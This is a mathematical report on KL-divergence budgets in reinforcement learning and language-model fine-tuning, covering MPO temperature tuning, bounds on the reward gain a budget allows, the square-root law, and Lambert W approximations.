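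Gradient descent makes more sense when the problem keeps changing. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced MPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that solves a budgeted problem of this kind at every update. The reference is the current policy, and the reward is the estimated long-run value of each action. MPO first computes the tilted distribution over actions, then trains a neural network to imitate it. The value estimates, the policy and the batch of data all change between updates, so an exact temperature for one batch would soon be out of date. MPO instead takes one gradient step on β per batch, alongside its updates to the networks.

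The paper uses a budget rather than a fixed β because the relative scale of rewards and divergences is arbitrary. It keeps ε at 0.1 nats in all its continuous-control experiments. When a hand-set entropy bonus replaced the tuned constraint, the algorithm did well only with the right setting, which differed from task to task. The comparison favours automatic tuning, although the replacement also changed how the policy was trained.

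Later versions kept the dual but changed the details. A follow-up by the same group, *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018), takes a few gradient steps per batch and resets β to a positive value whenever a step makes it negative. *V-MPO* (2019) limits the divergence of a joint distribution over states and actions. It calls this a nonparametric trust region, meaning a limit on the distribution itself rather than on the network's parameters. Yan searches only a bounded range of positive temperatures, then measures the resulting divergence and skips the policy update if it exceeds the budget by more than a set tolerance.

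Automatic tuning still requires a well-chosen ε. Ma, Nabati and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces*, tuned the temperature this way for policies that choose several actions at once. On a set of simplified Atari games, tuning with a budget of 1 nat consistently beat fixed temperatures. On ten full Atari games, a budget of 0.1 nats was too tight for the policy to learn at first, while 1 nat made training unstable after 50 million steps. Lowering the budget from 1 to 0.1 over the first 10 million samples avoided both problems. They ran only three random seeds per game, but one would expect these failures from steps that are too small or too large.

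### One budget for many contexts

If each context has its own budget, it also has its own temperature, and the algorithm runs separately for each context. If the budget limits the average divergence over contexts, the algorithm runs once to find the shared temperature, with KL(η) replaced by its average, which also rises with η. The test for whether the budget binds then uses the average of −ln p* over contexts.

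Suppose two contexts are equally likely, each has two arms, and the reference takes each arm half the time. The rewards are 0 and 1 in the first context and 0 and 0.2 in the second. The budget is 0.1 nats.

| Budget | Context | β | Probability of the better arm | KL (nats) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per context | First | 1.06 | 0.720 | 0.100 | 0.720 |
| Per context | Second | 0.21 | 0.720 | 0.100 | 0.144 |
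| Averaged | First | 0.73 | 0.798 | 0.191 | 0.798 |
| Averaged | Second | 0.73 | 0.568 | 0.009 | 0.114 |

The per-context budget produces identical policies, because each context gets the same divergence from the same reference, however little there is to gain. The averaged budget allots almost all the divergence to the first context, where the better arm is worth five times as much. Its average reward is higher, 0.456 against 0.432, but the first context's divergence is nearly twice the nominal budget. An averaged budget therefore suits someone who wants the most reward for a given total divergence and doesn't need a limit that holds for every context. MPO and its follow-up both average over states.

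A shared temperature also depends on contexts that may not have arrived yet. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Online Temperature Sampling* (Sima, Grama and colleagues, 2026) studies this difficulty in text generation, where the goal is to make a language model's output as varied as possible while limiting how improbable the text may be under the model. In this report's terms, the reference is uniform, the reward is the model's log-probability, and the task is to reach a given average reward with the least divergence. One budget covers the whole text, so a single shared temperature is again best.

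The best temperature is known only at the end of the text, so their algorithm solves the equation again at each token for the part already seen. It uses bisection or Newton's method, and falls back to an end of the allowed range when no solution exists. They prove that any method that always keeps to the budget must do worse on some inputs than the policy that is optimal in hindsight, by an amount that grows with how unevenly that policy uses its budget. In live generation with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the basic algorithm exceeded its budget, averaging 1.01 nats per token with a budget of 0.9 and 1.53 with a budget of 1.3. Holding part of the budget in reserve corrected the average.

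### When the partition function comes from samples

With too many actions to list, the sum inside A(η) has to come from a sample. Draw N actions from the reference policy, note their rewards r_1, …, r_N, and estimate

Â(η) = ln( (1/N) Σ_i exp(η r_i) )

Sampling N actions from the reference policy gives a smaller bandit in which each sampled action is an arm with reference probability 1/N. Bisection works unchanged on this bandit, as does gradient descent, which MPO uses for continuous actions. The solution is exact for the sample but can be wrong for the true reference policy.

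The four-arm example illustrates the error from small samples. If 20 draws give counts of (10, 6, 4, 0) for arms 1 to 4, the search returns η ≈ 3.45, which would use 0.615 nats under the true reference, 23% over budget. If the counts are (10, 5, 3, 2), it returns η ≈ 2.83, which would use only 0.45 nats. Neither sample is unusual, and 36% of 20-draw samples don't include arm 4.

The estimate gets worse as η grows because the sum comes to depend on a few high rewards. The relative variance of the estimated partition function, exp(Â), is

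(exp(A(2η) − 2A(η)) − 1) / N

With 100 draws in the example, the standard error is 11% of the true value at η = 3 and 30% at η = 10. As η grows, the relative variance approaches (1/p* − 1)/N. If a language model's best responses have a total probability of one in a million, reducing the standard error to 10% at very large η would take about 100 million draws. A sample of well under a million draws would usually contain none of those responses, and nothing in it would show that they were missing.

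Because the logarithm is concave, Â is also too low on average, so the sampled dual understates the best attainable reward on average. *GeMPO* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate problem with the policy fitted to the sample. Exponential weights tend to concentrate on a few high-value samples, which makes updates too greedy and statistically unstable. The paper proposes gentler weighting functions, such as powers of the reward above a threshold, which correspond to divergences other than KL.

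A sample also limits how much divergence the search can measure. The weights on N actions cannot diverge from uniform weights by more than ln N nats, which is 3.0 for 20 actions and 6.9 for 1,000. If ε is above this limit, the constraint never binds in the sample, and gradient descent pushes β towards zero. This may help to explain why training on a simulated football game collapsed at large budgets in the experiments with discrete diffusion policies. Ma and colleagues suggest that the policy became too deterministic and its data lost variety. Their largest budget was 10 nats, which cannot bind with fewer than about 22,000 sampled actions per state.

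Keeping ε well below ln N avoids the worst of this problem. Estimating the divergence again on fresh samples is a further check, since the temperature was chosen to meet the budget on the original sample.

### Limiting the divergence in the other direction

Some algorithms limit KL(π_ref‖π), with the reference first. Abdolmaleki and colleagues point out in the original MPO paper that Trust Region Policy Optimization and Proximal Policy Optimization measure policy change in this direction. MPO also uses this direction in its second stage, to stop the network from moving too far while it learns to imitate the tilted distribution.

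The best policy is then no longer an exponential tilt. With a multiplier λ for the budget and ν for the sum of the probabilities, setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

r(a) + λ π_ref(a)/π(a) − ν = 0

and hence

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) / (ν − r(a))

where ν is larger than every reward. Substituting this policy into the divergence leaves a function of ν alone:

f(ν) = Σ_a π_ref(a) ln(ν − r(a)) + ln Σ_a π_ref(a)/(ν − r(a))

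*Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Filippi, Cappé and Garivier, 2011) derives this solution and proves that f is convex and falls from infinity to zero as ν rises from the highest reward. It solves f(ν) = ε by Newton's method, starting from √(Var/(2ε)), where Var is the variance of the reward under the reference policy. This starting point comes from an approximation for large ν, so it suits only small budgets. In the four-arm example it is 0.34, which is below the highest reward, and f is undefined there. Bisection on ν avoids this problem and finds ν ≈ 1.043.

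| Constraint (0.5 nats) | Best policy | Expected reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy first | (0.109, 0.298, 0.368, 0.225) | 0.668 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Reference first | (0.171, 0.197, 0.220, 0.412) | 0.687 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

With the reference first in the KL divergence, the policy takes both the best and the worst arm more often than it does with the policy first. Raising the probability of a rare arm adds little to the divergence, because the reference gives that arm little weight in the average. Nearly abandoning a common arm adds a lot, and giving it zero probability makes the divergence infinite. The policy found with either direction exceeds the budget when the divergence is measured in the other, so a budget in nats means little unless the direction is specified.

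Actions with zero reference probability need special treatment because they add nothing directly to KL(π_ref‖π). The same case arises in the problem Filippi and colleagues studied, where an agent estimates from experience how likely each action is to lead to each next state. These estimates serve as the reference, and they are zero for states the agent has not yet reached. The agent plans with the most favourable probabilities compatible with its data, and the budget shrinks as the agent collects more data.

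Their algorithm first checks whether an action with zero reference probability has the highest reward of all, r₀. If it does and f(r₀) is below ε, the algorithm sets ν = r₀ and gives that action the probability

1 − exp(f(r₀) − ε)

The algorithm divides the remaining probability among the other actions in proportion to π_ref(a)/(r₀ − r(a)). In every other case, actions with zero reference probability stay at zero, and the algorithm solves f(ν) = ε as before.

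Suppose the example had a fifth arm with a reward of 1.2 that the reference never takes. Then f(1.2) ≈ 0.152, so with a budget of 0.5 nats the best policy takes the new arm 29% of the time. With any budget below 0.152 nats, the best policy never takes it.

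## How much reward a KL budget can buy

Bisection finds the highest expected reward for a given KL budget when every reward is known. If a developer knows only roughly how rewards vary under the reference policy, the dual problem still gives an upper limit on how much any policy within that budget could gain.

### A bound from the moment generating function

At any temperature, the dual's ceiling on the expected reward is βε + β ln E_ref[exp(r/β)]. Subtracting the reference's expected reward and writing η for 1/β turns this into a ceiling on the gain:

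E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ (ε + ψ(η)) / η for every η > 0

ψ(η) = ln E_ref[exp(η (r − E_ref[r]))]

The function ψ is the log moment generating function of the centred reward, and it equals A(η) − η E_ref[r]. It grows quickly if the reference often produces rewards far above its average. The tightest ceiling comes from the best choice of η:

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ inf_{η>0} (ε + ψ(η)) / η

The bound also follows in one line from the Gibbs variational principle, which *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives from an identity relating KL divergences. The same identity gives the least divergence needed for a gain of x, the largest value of ηx − ψ(η) over η. The infimum above is the inverse of this least divergence as a function of x. *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) states the inverse in this form and notes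 that it is concave in the budget.

There is no duality gap, so the infimum equals the best attainable gain when ψ is exact. In the four-arm example, this gain is 0.348, which raises the expected reward from 0.32 to the optimum of 0.668. Replacing ψ with a simpler function that is never smaller gives an upper bound on the gain instead of its exact value.

In finance, the same quantity is called the entropic value-at-risk. For a loss X at confidence level a, it is the infimum over t > 0 of ln(E[exp(tX)]/(1 − a))/t, which is the dual with a budget of −ln(1 − a). *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* (2015) gives the equivalent form as an extreme expectation over all distributions within a KL budget. A budget of half a nat corresponds to a confidence level of 39%. Mishura, Ralchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions*,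 remark that earlier authors had found an explicit formula only for the normal distribution. Their formulas for several others, including the exponential, use the Lambert W function.

### Gaussian rewards

If the reward has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ under the reference, then ψ(η) = σ²η²/2. The ceiling is ε/η + σ²η/2, which is lowest at η = √(2ε)/σ, and the gain is exactly

σ√(2ε)

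Tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean without changing its variance. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared shift divided by 2σ², so a budget of ε nats allows a shift of σ√(2ε). A gain of one standard deviation requires 0.5 nats, two require 2 nats, three require 4.5 and four require 8.

Kuhn and colleagues give the result for a continuous action with several components, such as the torques on a robot's joints. The reference draws the action from a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and the reward is linear, with weights θ. The best policy keeps the covariance and moves the mean by √(2ε) Σθ/√(θᵀΣθ). The mean of a component that doesn't affect the reward can therefore still move, if that component is correlated under the reference with one that does. Moving only the components that affect the reward would ignore this correlation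 and lead to more divergence for the same gain in reward.

### Bounds for other tails

A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ² if ψ(η) ≤ σ²η²/2 for every η, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². The same minimisation as before then shows that the gain is at most σ√(2ε). This bound uses the condition only at positive η. The condition at negative η limits how much expected reward a policy within the budget can lose. The parameter σ² is at least the variance of the reward, because ψ(η) is close to half the variance times η² when η is small.

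*LITE* (2025) uses this bound to limit a conditional expectation. Keeping only a fraction p of the reference's draws gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/p) nats, so the average reward of the kept draws can exceed the reference average by at most σ√(2 ln(1/p)). For the top tenth, this limit is 2.15σ, while the top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.75σ above the mean.

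Any reward confined to an interval of width b is sub-Gaussian with σ² = b²/4. The second derivative of ψ is the variance of the reward under the tilted policy, which cannot exceed b²/4, and integrating twice gives ψ(η) ≤ b²η²/8. For rewards between 0 and 1, the gain is therefore at most

√(ε/2)

This also follows from Pinsker's inequality, which says that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(KL/2). Mroueh writes the result as √(2M²ε), where M is the largest absolute reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is twice as large as necessary, but subtracting 0.5 from every reward halves M and recovers √(ε/2).

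Total variation is symmetric, so the range bound holds whichever policy comes first in the divergence. *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* (2022) uses the reference-first version for two-valued outcomes, and also bounds the new mean by 2(u + ε), where u is the old mean. The range bound is loose when high rewards are rare. For example, if u and ε are both 0.01, it limits the new mean to 0.08, while the second bound limits it to 0.04.

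Sub-gamma rewards can have heavier right tails, like those of an exponential distribution. The condition is ψ(η) ≤ σ²η²/(2(1 − cη)) for 0 < η < 1/c, where the scale c describes how slowly the tail decays. Substituting u = 1/η − c turns the ceiling into

cε + εu + σ²/(2u)

which is lowest at u = σ/√(2ε). The gain is then at most

√(2σ²ε) + cε

The linear term overtakes the square root once ε exceeds 2σ²/c².

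A sub-exponential reward satisfies the sub-Gaussian inequality only for |η| ≤ 1/b. The η that gives the tightest bound is small when the budget is small, so the bound is still σ√(2ε) up to ε = σ²/(2b²). For larger ε, the best permitted choice is η = 1/b, and the bound grows linearly as bε + σ²/(2b).

The table gives the largest possible gain, with σ = 1 for the first three classes, c = 0.5 for the sub-gamma case and b = 0.5 for the sub-exponential case.

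| Reward under the reference | 0.5 nats | 2 nats | 8 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Sub-exponential | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Sub-gamma | 1.25 | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last entry is 1 rather than 2 because no gain can exceed the range of the reward.

### The square-root law in language models

Several groups have found that the reward of a fine-tuned language model rises roughly with the square root of its KL divergence from the reference. Mroueh cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who saw this both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. He argues that the pattern reflects an information-theoretic limit. If rewards are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the reference, no policy with divergence ε can raise the expected reward by more than σ√(2ε), whatever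 algorithm trained it.

In his proof, he fixes a prompt, applies the bound to its responses, and then averages over prompts. The relevant σ is therefore the spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt. Differences between easy and hard prompts do not raise the bound, because the policy does not affect which prompts it receives.

The theorem covers best-of-n as well, because it holds for every policy. Under mild conditions, Mroueh shows that best-of-n has a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which limits its gain to

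σ√(2(ln n − (n − 1)/n))

With n = 16, the bound is 1.92σ. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77σ above the mean, only 0.15σ below the bound.

Mroueh prefers tail conditions to the range bound because reward models usually end in a linear layer whose output has no fixed limits. If there are finitely many possible responses, the rewards are still bounded, and hence sub-Gaussian for some σ. The smallest such σ matters, because a few responses with extreme rewards can make it much larger than the standard deviation.

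He suggests that one way to raise the bound on the gain is to find a reference policy whose rewards have heavier tails, which adds a linear term to the bound. A reference with a higher average reward would also help, because the same bound on the gain would apply from a higher starting point.

The argument about algorithms is sound, but it explains only why gains do not grow faster than the square root. A poor algorithm can use its KL budget on the wrong responses and gain far less than the maximum. If measured gains follow the curve closely, training must also be finding policies that are nearly optimal for their divergence. A square-root curve at low divergence also does not show that rewards have Gaussian tails, because almost any reward distribution gives one when the budget is small.

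*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) offers some evidence that the frontier matters more than the algorithm. It compares a new method with Proximal Policy Optimization on two datasets, one for summarising posts and one for helpful and harmless dialogue. Varying the penalty coefficient produced models with a range of divergences from the reference policy. The two methods had very similar curves of reward against divergence, and the differences seemed to be mostly noise. We would expect this if both methods were close to the frontier, but also if they had the same shortcomings.

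All of this concerns the reward that training maximises. Gains in a proxy reward may not carry over to the reward the developer wants.

### Bounds that use the Rényi divergence

Mroueh also asks whether knowing the tails under the new policy can tighten the ceiling. His answer uses the Rényi divergence of order α:

D_α(π‖π_ref) = ln( Σ_a π(a)^α π_ref(a)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1)

It increases with α and approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Suppose the reward is sub-Gaussian under both policies, with parameter σ_ref² under the reference and σ_π² under the new policy. Then for every α between 0 and 1,

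E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ √( 2 ((1 − α)σ_π² + ασ_ref²) D_α(π‖π_ref) / α )

As α approaches 1, this becomes the earlier bound. As α approaches 0, D_α/α approaches the KL divergence with the reference first, and only the tails under the new policy matter. Together the two limits give

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ √( 2 min(σ_ref² KL(π‖π_ref), σ_π² KL(π_ref‖π)) )

The new bound helps most when the new policy's rewards are tightly concentrated or when the divergence is smaller with the reference first. In the four-arm example, the best policy under a reference-first budget of 0.5 nats has a divergence of 0.69 nats in the usual direction. With σ² = 1/4 for both policies, the KL bound limits its gain to 0.59 and the new bound limits it to 0.50, while the actual gain is 0.37. The new bound doesn't improve on the KL bound for the best policy under the usual budget, because that policy's divergence is larger with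 the reference first, at 0.55 nats.

Unlike the KL bound, these limits require facts about the new policy, so a developer cannot compute them from the budget alone. Mroueh also overstates the result in the introduction by claiming that these limits show the square-root ceiling cannot be reached. Gaussian rewards reach it exactly, and every α gives the same bound for them.

For α below 1, replacing the KL limit with the same numerical limit on the Rényi divergence D_α cannot lower the maximum reward. D_α is never larger than the KL divergence in this range, so every policy within the KL budget also satisfies the Rényi limit. He suggests that the maximum might fall, citing experiments in which related divergences produced lower rewards, but those results need another explanation.

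Another theorem covers gains measured from m samples of each policy. It applies to the tilted policy with η > 1, and η also serves as the order of the Rényi divergence. For any t > 0, the measured gain is at most

σ_ref√(2 KL) + (D_η − KL)/η + 2t

with probability at least 1 − exp(−mt²/(2σ_ref²)) − exp(−m(η − 1)t), where both divergences are from the reference. This version assumes nothing about the tails under the new policy, and the middle term is the price. That term does not shrink as m grows. For Gaussian rewards with σ = 1 and η = 2, the true gain is 2, but the theorem allows a measured gain of 3 even with unlimited samples.

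### The small-budget approximation

At a small budget, the best η is about √(2ε/Var), the starting point suggested earlier for Newton's method, where Var is the variance of the reward under the reference. The expected reward rises by about Var for each unit of η, so the gain is about √(2 Var ε). Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derives the next term as well:

gain = √(2 Var ε) + κ₃ε/(3 Var) + O(ε^(3/2))

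Here κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive if the reward has a longer tail above its mean than below. The expansion requires the reward to vary under the reference and ψ to be finite for η near zero. The expansion explains why the square-root law is so common at small budgets, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Lam also considers a reward that depends on T independent draws from the same policy, where the budget applies to a single draw. This problem is not convex, but for small budgets the maximum gain still grows with the square root of the budget. The variance in the formula is now the variance of g(a), the sum over the T positions of the expected total reward given that action a occurs at that position.

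The formula √(2 Var ε) has the same form as the sub-Gaussian bound, but it uses the actual variance and is not an upper limit. In the four-arm example the variance is 0.1186, so with a budget of 0.5 nats the approximation gives 0.32 + 0.344 = 0.664, slightly below the optimum of 0.668. The range bound gives 0.32 + 0.5 = 0.82, which is a valid upper limit but a very loose one.

Using the smallest σ² for which σ²η²/2 ≥ ψ(η) at every positive η gives a much tighter bound. A numerical search finds that this σ² is 0.1237, only slightly more than the variance, and the resulting limit at a KL budget of 0.5 nats is 0.672.

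| Budget (nats) | Optimum | Range bound | Sub-Gaussian bound, σ² = 0.1237 | Approximation, one term | Approximation, two terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.477 | 0.544 | 0.477 | 0.474 | 0.479 |
| 0.5 | 0.668 | 0.820 | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.689 |
| 1 | 0.797 | 1.027 | 0.817 | 0.807 | 0.857 |
| 2 | 0.937 | 1.320 | 1.023 | 1.009 | 1.108 |

The one-term approximation underestimates the optimal reward at small budgets and overestimates it at large ones. Lam's second term improves the estimate at 0.1 nats but makes it worse at 0.5, where the omitted terms are no longer negligible. At 2 nats, every formula in the table exceeds 1, the highest reward of any arm. The square root keeps growing with the budget, while the optimal reward levels off as the policy concentrates on arm 4.

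## Lambert W approximations

When high rewards are rare, finding a bound tighter than the square-root bounds requires solving an equation in which the unknown appears both inside and outside a logarithm. The Lambert W function solves such equations.

### The function and its two branches

W(x) is the number w that satisfies

w e^w = x

As w rises from minus infinity to −1, the product w e^w falls from zero to its minimum of −1/e ≈ −0.368, then rises without limit as w increases further. The equation w e^w = x therefore has one real solution if x = −1/e or x ≥ 0, two if −1/e < x < 0, and none if x < −1/e. The principal branch, written W, gives the solution at or above −1. The lower branch, W₋₁, gives the solution at or below −1 and exists only for −1/e ≤ x < 0. At x = −0.1, W is about −0.112 and W₋₁ is about −3.577.

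Neither branch has a formula in elementary functions, but numerical software can evaluate both. *A splitting proximal method in portfolio optimization with entropic value-at-risk* (2026) mentions implementations in MATLAB and Maple.

For large x, the principal branch grows slightly more slowly than the logarithm. Taking logarithms of the definition gives W(x) = ln x − ln W(x). If x is at least e, then W(x) is at least 1, so W(x) ≤ ln x. Using this inequality on the right-hand side gives a lower limit as well:

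ln x − ln ln x ≤ W(x) ≤ ln x

For example, W(100) ≈ 3.39 and W(1,000,000) ≈ 11.38.

The derivations below mostly use one consequence of the definition. To solve y ln y = x for positive x, write y = e^w. The equation becomes w e^w = x, so

y = e^{W(x)} = x/W(x)

### Rewards of 0 or 1

Suppose an action earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, as when an automatic check marks a language model's answers right or wrong. The reference policy succeeds with probability p. Tilting multiplies the probabilities of all successful actions by one factor and those of all failing actions by another. If the new success rate is q, these factors are q/p and (1 − q)/(1 − p), so the divergence is

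kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the binary KL divergence, the KL divergence between two coin flips. It directly gives the budget needed to reach any target success rate. For example, raising the success rate from 1% to 90% takes 3.8 nats. To find the best success rate for a given budget ε, we solve kl(q‖p) = ε for the q above p. With a budget of ln(1/p) or more, the policy can always succeed.

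The equation has no simple solution because q appears in two logarithms. The failure term, however, is never positive when q is above p, so dropping it overstates the divergence. Any q with q ln(q/p) = ε therefore stays within the budget. Writing q = p e^w turns this equation into w e^w = ε/p, which gives a lower bound on the best success rate:

q ≥ ε/W(ε/p) for 0 < ε ≤ ln(1/p)

The restriction on ε keeps the right-hand side from exceeding 1.

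For the upper bound, use the inequality x ln(x/y) ≥ x − y, which follows from ln z ≤ z − 1 with z = y/x. Applied to the failure term, it gives

(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≥ (1 − q) − (1 − p) = p − q

Hence q ln(q/p) − q + p ≤ ε, or equivalently q ln(q/(ep)) ≤ ε − p. Writing q = ep·e^w turns this into w e^w ≤ (ε − p)/(ep), and so

q ≤ (ε − p)/W((ε − p)/(ep))

At ε = p, both the numerator and the denominator are zero, and the bound takes its limiting value, ep.

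With a budget of 1 nat, the bounds compare with the exact solution as follows.

| Reference success rate p | Lower bound | Exact | Upper bound | Range bound, p + √(ε/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.573 | 0.689 | 0.817 | 0.807 |
| 0.01 | 0.295 | 0.357 | 0.377 | 0.717 |
| 0.001 | 0.190 | 0.221 | 0.226 | 0.708 |
| 0.000001 | 0.088 | 0.095 | 0.096 | 0.707 |

The Lambert W bounds approach the exact value as success becomes rarer, while the range bound stays above 0.7. But when the reference policy's success rate p is 10%, the range bound is slightly better than the Lambert W upper bound. Reducing p from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the best achievable success rate only from 22% to 9.5%, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of p.

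Mixing two policies gives a simpler lower bound, q ≥ ε/ln(1/p). A policy that always succeeds has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the reference policy. Because KL divergence is convex, using that policy with probability ε/ln(1/p) and the reference policy otherwise keeps the divergence within ε. If the reference policy succeeds one time in a million and the budget is 1 nat, this mixture succeeds at least 7.2% of the time. The Lambert W lower bound is 8.8%, and tilting achieves 9.5%.

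The lower bound is least useful at very small budgets, where it gives a gain of only about ε, while the true gain is about √(2p(1 − p)ε). The upper bound gives a gain of about √(2pε) there, which has the correct square-root dependence on ε. The lower bound becomes exact when the budget reaches ln(1/p).

Newton's method can also start from either bound. The binary KL divergence is convex in q and increasing for q > p, so a Newton step from the upper bound gives a tighter upper bound. With p = 0.01 and ε = 1, one step lowers the upper bound from 0.3766 to 0.3575, compared with the exact value of 0.3573.

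Once q is available, the temperature needs no further search. Tilting multiplies the odds of success by e^η, so

η = ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))

In the same example, η ≈ 4.01 and β ≈ 0.25, so increasing the KL budget by 0.01 nats from this point raises the success rate by about 0.25 percentage points.

### Other rewards between 0 and 1

The upper bound also holds for any reward in [0, 1] whose mean under the reference policy is p. The function e^{ηr} is convex in r, so between 0 and 1 it lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints:

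e^{ηr} ≤ 1 − r + r e^η

Averaging over the reference policy gives

E_ref[e^{ηr}] ≤ 1 − p + p e^η

The right-hand side equals the value for a reward that is always 0 or 1 and has mean p. *Kullback–Leibler Upper Confidence Bounds for Optimal Sequential Allocation* (Cappé, Garivier and colleagues, 2013) traces this inequality to Hoeffding. The dual's upper bound for the original reward is therefore no higher than its bound for the 0-or-1 reward at every temperature, and the same is true of the lowest bound over all temperatures. Among all rewards in [0, 1] with mean p, the 0-or-1 reward allows the greatest gain.

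Coin flips give another way to see this. After choosing an action, flip a coin that lands heads with probability r(a). The overall probability of heads is the policy's expected reward. Replacing the action with the result of a flip discards information, and discarding information cannot increase the KL divergence between two policies. Hence

kl(E_π[r]‖E_ref[r]) ≤ KL(π‖π_ref)

Garivier, Hadiji and colleagues (2018) use this argument for bandit rewards in *KL-UCB-switch*. The lower bound does not carry over in the same way because, for instance, no policy could gain anything if every action earned exactly p.

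In the four-arm example, the reference's mean reward is 0.32 and the budget is 0.5 nats. The Lambert W upper bound is 1.035, which is vacuous because no arm has a reward above 1. Solving the binary equation exactly gives a bound of 0.805, slightly tighter than the range bound of 0.82 but still far above the optimum of 0.668. This bound is loose because it must also hold when every reward is 0 or 1, whereas half of the arms in the example have rewards in between.

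The upper bound can exceed 1 because it is exactly the highest mean attainable from a Poisson reward, which can be any non-negative whole number. Cappé and colleagues give q ln(q/p) − q + p as the KL divergence between Poisson distributions with means q and p, and a Poisson distribution remains Poisson after tilting. The bound reaches 1 at a budget of ln(1/p) − 1 + p, or 0.46 nats for p = 0.32, although a reward of 0 or 1 needs ln(1/p), or 1.14 nats, to guarantee success. The bound therefore works best when p is small and the budget is well below ln(1/p).

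### An exponentially distributed reward

For some unbounded rewards, the lower branch gives an exact solution. Suppose the reward under the reference policy is exponentially distributed with mean 1, so its density is e^{−r} for r ≥ 0. If reference responses never tie, scoring each response by minus the logarithm of the fraction of reference responses that beat it gives this distribution.

Tilting multiplies the density by e^{ηr}, giving an exponential density with mean

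m = 1/(1 − η) for η < 1

The KL divergence of this distribution from the original is m − 1 − ln m. Setting this equal to ε and rearranging gives

m − ln m = 1 + ε

m e^{−m} = e^{−1−ε}

(−m) e^{−m} = −e^{−1−ε}

The last equation has the form w e^w = x with w = −m. The new mean must be above 1, so w must be below −1, which selects the lower branch:

m = −W₋₁(−e^{−1−ε})

With a budget of 1 nat, the expected reward rises from 1 to about 3.15. The principal branch gives the other solution, 0.159, which is the lowest mean attainable with the same budget. The same formula gives the entropic value-at-risk of an exponentially distributed loss with mean 1.

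The sub-gamma bound is higher than the exact maximum mean. With σ² = 1 and c = 1, the bound is 1 + √(2ε) + ε, which is 3.41 at 1 nat and 13 at 8 nats, while the exact means are 3.15 and 11.4. At large budgets, each extra nat raises the mean by slightly more than 1, because β = m/(m − 1) approaches 1 from above. When β is 1 or less, the penalised problem has no solution, since moving the policy further from the reference can always improve the objective.

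If the original mean is s rather than 1, the new mean is also multiplied by s. A gamma distribution with shape α also stays a gamma distribution after tilting. Cappé and colleagues give its divergence as α times that of the exponential, so the same formula applies with ε/α in place of ε. With α = 4, a budget of 1 nat multiplies the mean by 1.88, compared with 3.15 for the exponential, because the rewards are less spread out relative to their mean.

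### The reward lost at a positive temperature

Someone who sets a temperature rather than a budget may want to know how far the tilted policy falls short of always taking the best action. Lu, Aghaei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs*, answer this for a uniform reference over A actions:

r_max − E_{π_η}[r] ≤ β W((A − 1)/e)

They regularise with an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty when the reference is uniform. Their proof looks for the rewards that make the shortfall as large as possible. At a stationary point, all actions other than the best must have the same reward. If the best action's reward is higher by Δ, the shortfall is

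(A − 1)Δ/(e^{Δ/β} + A − 1)

A small Δ costs little because the actions are almost equally good. A large Δ also costs little because the tilted policy almost always takes the best action. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(Δ/β − 1) e^{Δ/β − 1} = (A − 1)/e

so the worst gap is Δ = β(W((A − 1)/e) + 1). Substituting this value into the shortfall gives the bound.

Being the only stationary point does not by itself make a point the maximum, so the proof needs one more step. A direct argument avoids this problem and also allows an unequal reference. Let p* be the total reference probability of the best actions, assumed to be less than 1, and let

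w = W((1 − p*)/(e p*))

Measure each action's gap in units of temperature, d(a) = (r_max − r(a))/β. The shortfall divided by β is then

Σ π_ref(a) d(a) e^{−d(a)} / (p* + Σ π_ref(a) e^{−d(a)})

where both sums cover only the actions that are not the best. This ratio is at most w exactly when

Σ π_ref(a) (d(a) − w) e^{−d(a)} ≤ w p*

The function (d − w)e^{−d} is highest at d = w + 1, where it equals e^{−w−1}. The left-hand side is therefore at most (1 − p*) e^{−w−1}. By the definition of w, this equals w p*, which proves

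r_max − E_{π_η}[r] ≤ β W((1 − p*)/(e p*))

With a uniform reference and a single best action, p* = 1/A, so (1 − p*)/p* = A − 1, which recovers the published lemma.

In the four-arm example, p* = 0.05 and w ≈ 1.52. At β ≈ 0.331, the temperature that uses half a nat of KL, the bound on the shortfall is about 0.50, while the actual shortfall is 0.33. The bound would be exact if arms 1 to 3 all had a reward of about 0.165. Their actual rewards differ, and arm 3, which the policy takes most often, has a reward only 0.2 below the best.

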